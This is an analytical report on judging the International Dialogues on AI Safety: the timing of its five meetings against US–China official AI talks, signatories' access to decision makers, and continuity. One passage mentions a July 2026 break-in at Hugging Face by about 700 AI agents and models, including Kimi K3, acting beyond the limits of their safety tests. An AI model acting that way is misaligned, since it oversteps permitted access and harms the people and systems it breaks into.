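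The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term "policy window" for a period when policy change is more likely. He argued that a window opens when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, and that it usually closes soon. Some windows open on a schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal, and others follow a crisis.

For AI, this condition is easier to meet than ripeness because the rivalry can continue. It requires only that some officials have a problem they cannot solve. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents does not need strategic trust first, only that both countries acknowledge they are vulnerable. A window can also open in only one capital, whereas a stalemate has to hurt both sides.

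But hindsight is a problem here too. If a ministry adopts an idea, a historian can always say that the ministry was searching for one. Evaluators can use Capie's finding only if someone can list the signs that a ministry is searching before the outcome is known.

### Signs to record in advance

The easiest sign to record is a scheduled official meeting. The evaluator should note when governments announced it, whether AI is on the agenda, and when the drafting will probably finish, because governments tend to stop considering new ideas before the leaders arrive. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York days before Trump received Xi in Washington. By the end of their meeting on 20 September the dialogue was in place and the Americans had proposed an alert system. A scientist who waited until the Washington summit to propose a different design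 for the system would probably have been too late.

A recent incident can also make governments more receptive, but it must come before the decision it is meant to explain. Reporters often link the 2026 talks to the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents, but Trump and Xi had already discussed an AI dialogue in May. In April, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, and Chow says this raised concern at a high level in both countries. The July attack may still have helped turn a vague idea into a formal one. It also matters whose systems misbehaved. Welch lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the limits of their safety tests, so officials in Beijing had a domestic example.

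On Capie's account, a ministry's request for advice should be the best sign, but it is the hardest for an outsider to see. Outsiders can see when a government publishes a consultation, commissions a report or advertises for technical staff. The evaluator also has to check what the officials want advice about. Six months of consultation before the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments put help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Scientists who took that consultation as a request for red lines would have misread it.

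A more promising sign came in June 2026, when Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before its release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order named the Treasury among the lead agencies but did not specify what officials should do with that time beyond identifying such models. The officials had a new job and few settled methods for doing it. An evaluator could have recorded this in June, five months before Bessent said he wanted to compare testing methods with China.

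Leaders' public statements are plentiful but less reliable. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report that Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in the same city, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A statement is more useful as evidence if it commits someone to act by a set date. The evaluator should record each statement with any contrary statement from the same month, and fill in all four signs separately for each government.

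### What the two governments did

The table places official contacts on AI between the United States and China alongside the five IDAIS meetings.

| Date | Official step | IDAIS meeting |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | Ditchley Park |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Both governments attend the Bletchley summit | |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | |
| 10–11 March 2024 | | Beijing |
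| 14 May 2024 | Delegations meet in Geneva | |
| 5–8 September 2024 | | Venice |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi say humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| 22–25 July 2025 | | Shanghai |
| 17–19 April 2026 | | London |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss an AI dialogue in Beijing | |
| September 2026 | A new dialogue begins; Trump and Xi agree on an incident channel | |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss human control of AI in Shenzhen | |
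| 27 November 2026 | Reported date of the next dialogue | |

The American and Chinese governments both attended the Bletchley summit, along with many others. Two weeks later, in California, Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should hold bilateral talks. The delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry.

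Six months later, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, but the two presidents made it themselves. Biden's party had lost the election eleven days earlier, and he left office in January 2025.

The Geneva delegations never held a second round, and 28 months passed before the two governments held another official dialogue on AI. Both governments remained active on AI during that time, so a scientist dialogue could still have found interested officials in either capital. In July 2025, the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. By the summer of 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish the organization.

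Accounts differ on whether China and the United States agreed to new AI talks at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. Chow wrote in July that they had agreed to a new round, with few details, while Lim and Kok wrote in September that the leaders had discussed the idea but had not formalised it. Months passed with little visible progress. Asked on 7 September whether talks were coming, the Chinese side said only that the two countries were in contact about AI (李 2026, *中美将举行人工智能对话？*). The next day, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the output of American models, and Beijing called the charge groundless.

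The dialogue began less than two weeks later. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called it the first on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. That description excludes the Geneva talks, which took place through a separate channel. Bessent and He, who run the trade talks, led the new dialogue.

At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), using Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called it the China-US AI Dialogue. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue the exchanges, but also stressed the central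 role of the United Nations in governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*).

**The exchange due by November.** Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November, in remarks to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the Chinese government's public summary of the September agreement did not list these topics.

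Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI should not conduct major military operations without a human involved. That goes further than the Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The Americans have not said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question the Czech article raises.

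So the leaders did exchange views on AI in November, but it is less clear whether their officials held the planned working session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both governments had confirmed the session for 27 November and were preparing for it within their trade consultations. It is the only such report, and it was published before the session was due. An early-December preview of the next Trump–Xi meeting, *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), mentions the September and November summits but no session on the 27th. Neither side has published an exchange of testing methods.

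An evaluator who had predicted in September that "an exchange" would take place by the end of November would now have to decide whether an hour of talks between two presidents counted. A better prediction would have specified a meeting of named delegations and a published account from each side.

Scientists seem to have an opportunity to influence policy for now. EconoTimes reports that the public statements do not specify who would staff the alert channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Scientists can help with at least the last two questions. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation reportedly on the agenda. But because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a trade dispute could end that opportunity, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

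### Where the five meetings fall

The Ditchley Park dialogue took place when governments were showing plenty of interest in AI. The Bletchley summit was weeks away, and Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that October. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech on the dangers of AI five days before the scientists' statement came out. But the British government had published its aims for the summit in early September, and the statement appeared only the day before the summit opened. The scientists were well placed to influence the discussion, but it was very late to influence an agreed text.

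The Beijing dialogue in March 2024 was better timed. Biden and Xi had promised talks, officials had said in January that these would happen in the spring, and the delegations did not meet until May. That gave scientists two months to brief the people preparing for the Geneva talks. An evaluator could have recorded all this at the time, and also that Chinese officials came to hear the red lines.

The Venice dialogue would have scored poorly on timing. By September 2024, the Geneva meeting had ended without a date for another round, and the American election was two months away. The Lima commitment still followed ten weeks later. The signs would not have predicted it, which is a reason to treat them as evidence about the odds and to keep recording them after a bad start.

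The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai shows why each government needs its own record. It ended the day before China's main annual AI conference opened in the same city, and Li Qiang proposed his new organisation at the conference. On the second day of the scientists' meeting, the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. Chinese officials were evidently seeking proposals on international cooperation, while American officials showed little interest, and no official dialogue on AI was scheduled.

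The **London** meeting took place in the month of the Mythos release, a month before Trump's visit to Beijing. The new model had drawn officials' attention to cyberattacks, one of the scientists' two main worries. On timing alone, London looks as promising as the Beijing meeting two years earlier. But good timing helps only if someone takes the ideas to officials, and there is no record of a briefing for officials in London.

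### Meetings that look better or worse than they were

Four of the five meetings took place within about ten weeks before an official step. Ditchley came days or weeks before Bletchley, Beijing nine weeks before Geneva, Venice ten weeks before Lima, and London about a month before the May 2026 summit. Only Shanghai had no official step soon after it. Someone who did not know the history could conclude that scientists' meetings prompt governments to talk, and that something went wrong in Shanghai.

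By a rough calculation, the pattern is only weak evidence. The official steps in the table fall into six clusters, in November 2023, May 2024, November 2024, and May, September and November 2026. The three months before each cluster, counting overlapping months once, cover about 15 of the 38 months from October 2023 to November 2026. A meeting on a random date would therefore have about a 40 per cent chance of falling within three months before an official step. With five random dates, at least four would do so about one time in ten.

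The organisers also chose their dates with Bletchley in mind, so the timing would look the same even if no official ever read a statement. Almost any talks held while governments are already preparing to act will look effective.

Talks held when governments aren't negotiating have the opposite problem. In 2003, after official negotiations had broken down, unofficial but well-connected Israelis and Palestinians produced the Geneva Accord, a complete plan for two states. Neither government adopted it, so it counts as a failure if adoption is the measure. But a detailed plan that experts on both sides had accepted might still have been valuable if negotiations had resumed. Shanghai could be a smaller example. Its participants met while the two governments had no official dialogue on AI, and some of what they discussed, such as testing before release, was on the American agenda sixteen months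 later.

The kind of meeting should also suit the period. Fisher and colleagues propose a model in which the right form of dialogue depends on how far a conflict has escalated, though they describe parts of it as tentative. They also separate dialogues meant to produce proposals for official talks from those meant mainly to build relationships. When no official talks are in prospect, such proposals can't be used for a while, so it makes sense to spend more effort on building contacts who will still respond in two years. IDAIS has published proposals to governments after every meeting, whatever the state of official relations. An evaluator could reasonably ask whether the Shanghai meeting needed a different plan from those in Beijing or London.

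The claim that a meeting "kept the ideas alive" needs a deadline and a test, because the organisers of a useless meeting would say the same. For Shanghai, the reopening of official talks in September 2026 provides both. If the meeting preserved something, at least one official who prepared those talks should have used its text, or called somebody they met through it, by the time the two governments settle how their alert channel will work. The evaluator would also have to check that the official did not get the same thing from the UN's panel or another science process.

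## Judging access to decision makers

Even a well-timed proposal has to reach the right official. Participants have access if they can reach the people making a particular decision, and those people differ from one decision to the next. When the United States and China restarted their AI talks in September 2026, the officials who run their trade talks also led the AI talks. A scientist with good friends in the Chinese foreign ministry may have had no way to reach those officials.

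### What closeness gives and what it costs

Most writers on Track II diplomacy think well-connected participants help. Carson (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, studied two unofficial projects, one on the Old City of Jerusalem and one on an international security force for a future Israeli–Palestinian peace. Both recruited influential people with close ties to officials, which Carson treats as a strategy that earlier research had shown to work. But the two governments were not negotiating while the projects ran, so Carson found it hard to say whether the strategy had worked in these cases.

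*Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) reports the opposite complaint about talks on the wars in Yemen and Syria. It draws on 31 interviews and on workshops with 25 people who had organised, funded or joined such talks. One workshop participant thought Track II had expanded to include too many people without connections to the official talks, which hindered transfer. Women were better represented in the unofficial talks than in the official ones, but often in initiatives with no link to the negotiations, so inviting more people does not by itself give a dialogue more access.

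Hussein Agha, Shai Feldman, Ahmad Khalidi and Zeev Schiff went further in their book on Track II in the Middle East, arguing that such talks need a senior political patron on each side who protects the talks, hears the results and can carry them into government. In the 1993 Oslo talks, Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, played this role, backing two Israeli academics until his government was ready to send an official. But a patron can fail. Agha and Khalidi helped draft an unofficial peace plan under Beilin and the Palestinian leader Mahmoud Abbas, which was finished days before an assassin killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995. Rabin's successor did not adopt it. Nobody has publicly identified a serving minister in Washington or Beijing as a patron of IDAIS.

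In 2000, Herman Kraft, a political scientist at the University of the Philippines, described what he called the autonomy dilemma. He was writing about the Southeast Asian think tanks whose 1991 proposal had preceded the ASEAN Regional Forum. Their closeness to their governments got them a hearing but made it harder for them to propose anything those governments disliked, so officials risked hearing their own opinions back. A dialogue that moves closer to government gains influence but loses independence of thought, and Kraft saw no easy way to have both.

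A dialogue's closeness to governments can also determine who may take part. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, an unofficial network founded in 1993, admitted Taiwanese scholars to its working groups only as individuals, because China would not otherwise have joined.

An evaluator can look for signs of independence in the texts by checking whether participants signed anything their own government or industry would dislike. The London statement, in the version Tsinghua University published, contains two modest signs. It says delayed release is particularly important for open-weight models, whose files cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed it even though Chinese companies are prominent in releasing such models. The statement also calls for a legal compact, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley signed it when the American government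 preferred voluntary commitments.

Unequal access to decision makers causes a different problem. Fisher and colleagues list equal social status among the conditions under which contact between hostile groups works best. If one side sends people who report to a ministry and the other sends professors who don't report to government, the professors may speak more freely and learn less, and each side may misjudge how much influence the other has at home.

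### Water and Jerusalem

The most useful study for an evaluator of IDAIS is *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009). Political scientist Esra Cuhadar compared four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem to find out what each contributed to official negotiations and policy, and how. The conflict and the two governments were the same in every case, but water is a largely technical issue, while Jerusalem is one of the most emotional in the dispute.

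She separated influence on the process of negotiation, for example when negotiators arrive understanding the other side's needs, from influence on its outcome, when a dialogue's ideas end up in what the parties agree. On both issues, the organisers relied mainly on working with influential people and had more success with the process than with the outcome. A technical subject therefore did not make agreement easy to influence, which matters for anyone who expects scientists to succeed with AI because the questions are scientific.

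Cuhadar found one case in which transfer to the outcome succeeded. The initiative had carried out its strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and the political will existed. Participants control at most the first of these conditions. One success is not enough to tell whether all three were necessary.

Transfer to one side only, the obstacle that Fisher and colleagues took from her study, could involve people as well as ideas. It can cause trouble because one negotiator has spent months with a proposal, knows its strengths and has had time to prepare fallback positions, while the other is seeing it for the first time and knows that the opposing side already likes it. The participants wrote the proposal jointly, but to the second negotiator it now looks like the other side's demand.

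A mediator who knows the unofficial work can sometimes correct this by briefing the side that missed it. Carson found that the positions third parties held affected how much transfer the two projects achieved. The AI talks between the United States and China have no mediator. Singapore or the United Nations could brief both governments, but neither can make the US government pay attention.

### A coding procedure

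An evaluator can estimate access from a signatory list in an afternoon if they fix the rules before counting. Each signatory goes in the first category below that fits.

- **Serving official:** holds a full-time post in a government or an intergovernmental organisation.
- **State institute:** works for a research body, other than a university, that a government set up or largely funds.
- **Former official:** once held a senior public post.
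- **Formal adviser:** sits on or chairs a body that a government or the UN appointed to give advice.
- **Company staff:** works for a business that builds, sells or finances AI.
- **Academic:** works at a university, with no known advisory post.
- **Non-profit staff:** works for a charity or think tank, including the organisers themselves.

The last category is necessary because the organisers sign their own statements. Each person's country is the one where they mainly work, since a Chinese doctoral student in Zurich probably has no access to decision makers in Beijing. The evaluator should use the post each person held on the day of signing, and a second person should code the same list without seeing the evaluator's answers. If the two disagree about more than a few names, the definitions need revising.

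The order is a rough guess about access and will be wrong for some individuals. A famous professor may get a minister on the phone sooner than a middle manager in a ministry can. The order is based on formal position, which an outsider can check, and does not account for friendships.

### The counts

International Dialogues on AI Safety publishes signatory lists for its first four meetings, with 19 names for Ditchley Park, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. The analysis excludes London because Tsinghua University's report names only the four founders among the signatories. The results below come from applying the procedure to the four lists, with a few public careers checked from general knowledge.

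| Category | Ditchley, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving official | OECD 1 | 0 | Singapore 1 | 0 |
| State institute | China 2 | China 4, Singapore 1 | China 5, Singapore 1 | China 4 |
| Former official | US 1, UK 1 | China 1 | US 2, China 1, Ireland 1 | US 1, China 1 |
| Formal adviser | Canada 1 | China 1, Canada 1 | China 1, Canada 1, Germany 1 | China 1, Canada 1 |
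| Company staff | 0 | China 4 | China 1, US 1 | China 2, US 1 |
| Academic | US 4, China 2, Canada 2, UK 1, Switzerland 1 | China 3, US 3, Canada 2, UK 2 | China 3, US 2, Canada 1, UK 1, Switzerland 1 | China 6, US 3, UK 2, Canada 1, Switzerland 1 |
| Non-profit staff | US 2, UK 1 | US 2 | US 6 | US 5, China 1 |
| Not coded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

The lists contain 106 signatures, many of them from people who signed more than once. Only two belong to serving officials: Karine Perset of the OECD, who signed at Ditchley, and Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, who signed at Venice. Neither worked for the government of the United States or China, the countries that build the most advanced models.

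People who work in China account for 43 signatures, and 21 of those are in the first four categories. People who work in the United States account for 33 signatures, and only four of those are in the same categories, all from former officials.

### Names that are hard to code

The list gives no affiliation for **Fu Ying**, so a coder who relied on it alone would have to leave out one of its best-connected people. She was a Chinese vice foreign minister and an ambassador, and later chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, so she counts as a former official. She has since worked on international security at Tsinghua University.

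**Xue Lan** is a formal adviser because he chairs an expert committee on AI governance that China's science ministry set up in 2019. The list includes only his Tsinghua posts, which would make him an academic. He probably has more access to the people who write Chinese AI policy than Fu Ying does, although the procedure ranks him below her.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under China's industry ministry. Two of its staff, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed in Shanghai. Their colleagues help write standards and policy papers, so a strict coder could count the two as serving officials. Wei and Hu also chair working groups in an industry alliance whose secretariat is CAICT. On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, CAICT led the release of updated voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, according to Secrss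 (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site. The update added passages on international cooperation and on risks from the most advanced models. One day is too short for the scientists to have changed the text, but Wei and Hu could influence the next version, and an evaluator should compare it with this one when it appears.

**Ed Felten** appears on the Ditchley list as a Princeton professor. He had been deputy chief technology officer in Barack Obama's White House, and at the time of the meeting he was also a part-time member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes. The rule requires a full-time post, so he counts as a former official. A looser rule would make him the only serving American official on any of the lists, but he still had no access to the decision, because his board had no say over AI safety.

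Dan Baer also has no affiliation on the list. He is almost certainly Daniel Baer, Obama's ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, who later worked at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed in Venice with him. Cuéllar counts as a former official because he was a judge on California's Supreme Court and had worked in Obama's White House. Maria Eitel and Benjamin Prud'homme, the others without affiliations, are uncoded because the lists do not show in what capacity they signed.

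The numbers depend most on how the coder defines a state institute. The definition used here includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which receive government money but work mainly as research laboratories. Without them, the Chinese signatures in the first four categories fall from 21 to 11. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is counted as academic because Yao runs it and its people on the lists are Tsinghua professors, but it could reasonably be called a state institute, which would raise the figure to 28. Staff of the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI account for 13 of the 33 American signatures. If the coder leaves them out, former officials account for four of the remaining 20, or 20 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for China on the narrowest definition. With those choices, the gap in numbers almost disappears.

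The Chinese and American signatories have different kinds of access. The Chinese signatories include people whose current job is to advise a ministry or work under one. The three American former officials had all served under Obama, and such contacts become less useful when the other party takes office. By the time of the Shanghai meeting, Baer could have called former colleagues, but they no longer made policy.

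The lists also contain mistakes. They give some people posts they held only later, so Gillian Hadfield appears at Johns Hopkins in 2023 although the organisers' account of Beijing places her at Toronto. The Beijing list has Kwok-Yan Lam as head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which Singapore designated two months after that meeting. Perset's entry includes a professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, probably copied from the name above hers. FAR.AI's version of *International Dialogues on AI Safety* marks Zhang and Dawn Song as Venice signatories, but neither is on the Venice list. It also marks Conor McGurk, co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, as a signatory at Ditchley and Beijing, but he is on neither list. ITU provides an independent check on the Ditchley list, citing the statement under the same 19 names and dating the meeting to 18–20 October 2023. The newsletter AI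 Safety in China counted British government officials among the Beijing signatories, but the published list has none. They may have attended without signing.

### Officials in Beijing, and in Washington

The briefings for Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai have no known American equivalent. The organisers do not say which countries the policymakers in Venice came from. Neither they nor Tsinghua describes any meeting with American officials in Washington, or with named American officials elsewhere.

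That does not prove there was none. Staff in Congress and federal agencies regularly take private briefings, and participants would have little reason to announce one. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* states that the organisation is a non-profit registered in the United States, which makes it well placed to arrange them. American tax law limits how much such a body may lobby on legislation but doesn't stop it from explaining a statement to officials. An evaluator should ask the organisers for a list of American briefings, with dates and offices, and count a refusal as missing information.

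Some of the scientists also had access to American decision makers before the dialogues. Russell and Yoshua Bengio testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate in July 2023, three months before Ditchley. A senator who later repeated their ideas may have heard them at the hearing.

The location of the meetings explains part of the difference. Chinese officials could attend a session in Beijing without leaving the city, but none of the five meetings took place in the United States. A sixth in Washington might show whether American officials were unwilling to attend or only too far away. They may well be unwilling. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Aletihad (2026). The same article reports that the United States nevertheless signed the main summit statement, after refusing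 to sign the previous year's. Despite the delegation's public position, some of its staff may still be willing to read a technical paper on testing.

If the difference is real, Cuhadar's finding applies directly. Chinese officials would have heard the red lines from the scientists themselves in 2024 and the call for global checks in 2025. American officials preparing for the September 2026 talks would have met the same ideas either in a published text or as a Chinese position. Some in Washington already suspect that talk of cooperation is a way to slow America down, and Beijing's approval of these ideas would confirm their suspicion.

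### Companies, institutes and third countries

The organisers have a fair reply, which is that the scientists can influence American policy without meeting the American government.

Companies are the most obvious route, because the American ones have access to the White House. Tanner and colleagues observed that corporate leaders were now taking part in the AI meetings of summer 2026. However, the American companies are nearly absent from the signatory lists. Of the six firms that signed the White House accord in September 2026, only Anthropic had an employee on any of the four lists, the researcher Sam Bowman, who signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advised xAI. Nobody from OpenAI, Google, Meta or Nvidia signed. The Chinese signatories included the founder of Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder of StepFun. So the company route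 has the same imbalance as the government one, at least on paper. Bowman could still matter a great deal if Anthropic adopted something from Venice and its competitors copied it. An evaluator could look for signs of this in Anthropic's published safety rules.

AI safety institutes offer scientists a second route to governments, because their staff test models for governments and need the kind of detail scientists can supply. Eleven weeks after the Venice dialogue, the institutes of ten members, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Singapore, launched a joint network in San Francisco, according to its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Lam, of Singapore's institute, had signed the statements in both Beijing and Venice and could have taken their ideas to the network. China is not a member, so the American side is, unusually, easier to reach.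 But this route depends on Washington's goodwill. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the Trump administration lifted its block on early access in October 2026. Until then, a British tester who agreed with the whole London statement could not have applied it to American models before release.

The scientists' access is best documented in third countries. The contributors the Singapore AI Safety Institute named for Singapore's own exchange in May 2026 include four people who had signed an IDAIS statement: Hu, Ong, Pan Xudong of Fudan University and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum. At the Delhi summit, Russell and Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, took part in the same session on international coordination. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records proposals there for incident reporting and an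 international response centre. Bengio has the widest reach. By July 2026 he was co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, while still leading the *International AI Safety Report*.

Some of these governments have since asked for things the scientists want. Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius* reports that in September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries, including Singapore, Canada, Ireland and Germany, called for mandatory tests and independent evaluation of advanced models. They also suggested that UN members consider an institution to set standards, ensure checks and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The article adds that neither the United States nor China signed. People from Singapore, Canada,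 Ireland and Germany had signed IDAIS statements, but the idea of an international AI agency was already widespread, and nothing yet connects the leaders' text to any of the signatories.

A third country can pass an idea on, but the two governments that matter most may decline it. According to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026), a blog post and so a weak source, China backed the 2026 edition of Bengio's report and the United States refused to. If that is right, the indirect route through government-appointed advisers was as uneven as the direct one, and in the same direction.

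An evaluator can also ask for evidence of influence through institutes and third countries. A claim about institutes needs a test protocol that contains the scientists' wording or method. A claim about a third country such as Singapore needs evidence that the idea entered Singapore's position and that an American or Chinese official then took it from there. If organisers say only that their influence is indirect, an evaluator has no specific step to check.

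### "Officials expressed enthusiasm"

The strongest published evidence that the scientists persuaded anyone in government is the organisers' statement that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines. This is very weak evidence of influence, but it deserves some weight because it implies that the meeting took place and that the officials didn't object.

The organisers wrote this account, and they need donors and future participants. The officials are anonymous, so nobody can ask them what they meant or find out whether any of them works on AI. The organisers also don't say what the officials were enthusiastic about. An official might warmly support "international cooperation", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy, without intending to ban a self-copying system.

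Organisers' reports that officials were enthusiastic about a proposal are weak evidence that the officials will act on it. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance of action at 20 per cent. Organisers might report enthusiasm perhaps 90 per cent of the time if the officials were going to act, and perhaps 80 per cent of the time if they were only being polite. The report would then raise the evaluator's estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but similar ones give a similar result because organisers report enthusiasm almost as often when officials are polite as when they are persuaded.

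The organisers' account of Shanghai doesn't include any reaction. For the same reason, that doesn't show the reception was cooler.

Interested officials usually spend time on the subject. They ask for the technical annex, send a junior colleague to the next session, invite a signatory to comment on a draft, or put the subject on the agenda of a meeting the scientists don't attend. The organisers could record these requests and, without publishing names, give an evaluator the ministry, date and content of each in confidence. For the American side, even one such request from the Treasury or the Commerce Department would be better evidence of access than all four signatory lists together.

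## Judging continuity and funding

An official who asks for a technical annex after a briefing may have questions about it six months later, and a single event rarely leaves anyone responsible for answering them. Most organisers of unofficial talks therefore prefer a series, which needs funding that lasts longer than one meeting.

### Why repetition should help

At a first meeting, participants have to guess whom they can trust. A scientist who admits over dinner that her laboratory has no good test for deception finds out only later whether her foreign colleagues kept it to themselves. If they did, she can say more at the next meeting. Someone who promises to run a safety test will also be more careful about it if he has to report the result to the same people in six months.

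Repeated meetings also help participants learn what governments will accept. They can take a proposal home, hear what a ministry dislikes about it, and revise it together at the next meeting, which a one-off event doesn't allow.

Some of the most useful work happens between meetings, and coordinating with official negotiations takes months of contact. In the conflict over Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova, the organisers of one series of unofficial talks consulted the official mediators and held some meetings for the negotiators themselves. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013) reports that principles from the unofficial talks eventually led to several joint declarations and memoranda.

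### Sustained and one-off talks

*Bridging Divides* came out of a policy workshop at Princeton University. Eleven students, directed by the former American ambassador Daniel Kurtzer, interviewed 80 organisers and participants in Europe and the Middle East about whether the United States should use Track II talks more, and recommended that it should. Two of their cases are relevant to continuity.

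The shorter case is Tajikistan. Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, first brought together people from the factions in its civil war in March 1993. The group met six times in about a year and agreed on principles for negotiation just before official UN talks began in 1994. According to Allen and colleagues, people in the UN talks could then draw on relationships they had formed in the unofficial meetings.

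The longer case is the series of dialogues between influential Americans and Iranians, which ran for more than ten years. Mohammad Javad Zarif took part and was Iran's foreign minister when it signed an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013. Puneet Talwar took part on the American side and later had an important role in the official and secret talks. The students also compared the agreement with proposals that American participants had published. The 2008 proposals would have allowed work on nuclear fuel inside Iran only under a multilateral arrangement. By 2013 a proposal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to between 3.5 and 5 per cent, and the agreement set a limit of 5 per cent.

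This is the best evidence in the workshop's report that continuity helps, because an outsider can follow the people and the proposals over several years. But the governments were also talking to each other. In 2012, official negotiators had asked Iran to stop enriching uranium to 20 per cent, so the later unofficial proposals may have been based on the official ones.

Funders and participants tend to abandon talks that are going badly, so a dialogue that lasts ten years was probably promising to begin with. Its length may be as much a result of success as a cause. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare series of meetings with single meetings on similar conflicts, and the workshop's report does not do this. Allen and colleagues complain that few independent observers have tried to measure the effects of Track II at all, but they cite Tobias Böhmelt's data on 345 instances of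 Track II diplomacy in 70 conflicts. Researchers could add the number of meetings in each instance and check whether longer series did better.

The evidence on funding is weaker still. The workshop's table of contents lists an appendix on "funding and effectiveness", but the appendix only estimates that ten major American funders spent between $1.2 million and $3.9 million a year on Track II from 2002 to 2011. It doesn't test whether better-funded dialogues achieved more. An evaluator can reasonably expect a dialogue to suffer when its money runs out, but has no research showing that a three-year grant produces more transfer than a one-year grant.

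### Gaps and returning signatories

Three measures are practical for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): the gap between meetings, the share of signatories who return, and the length and spread of the funding. The gaps in the table run from the end of one meeting to the start of the next, using ITU's dates for Ditchley Park. The other rows come from the signatory lists that IDAIS publishes. "Outside signatories" leaves out staff of the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, who attend as part of their jobs.

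| | Ditchley to Beijing | Beijing to Venice | Venice to Shanghai | Shanghai to London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 4.7 months | 5.8 months | 10.4 months | 8.7 months |
| Signatories who signed again at the next meeting | 11 of 19 | 15 of 24 | 18 of 31 | No full list |
| Outside signatories who did so | 9 of 17 | 13 of 22 | 14 of 26 | No full list |
| Newcomers at the later meeting | 13 of 24 | 15 of 31 | 11 of 32 | No full list |

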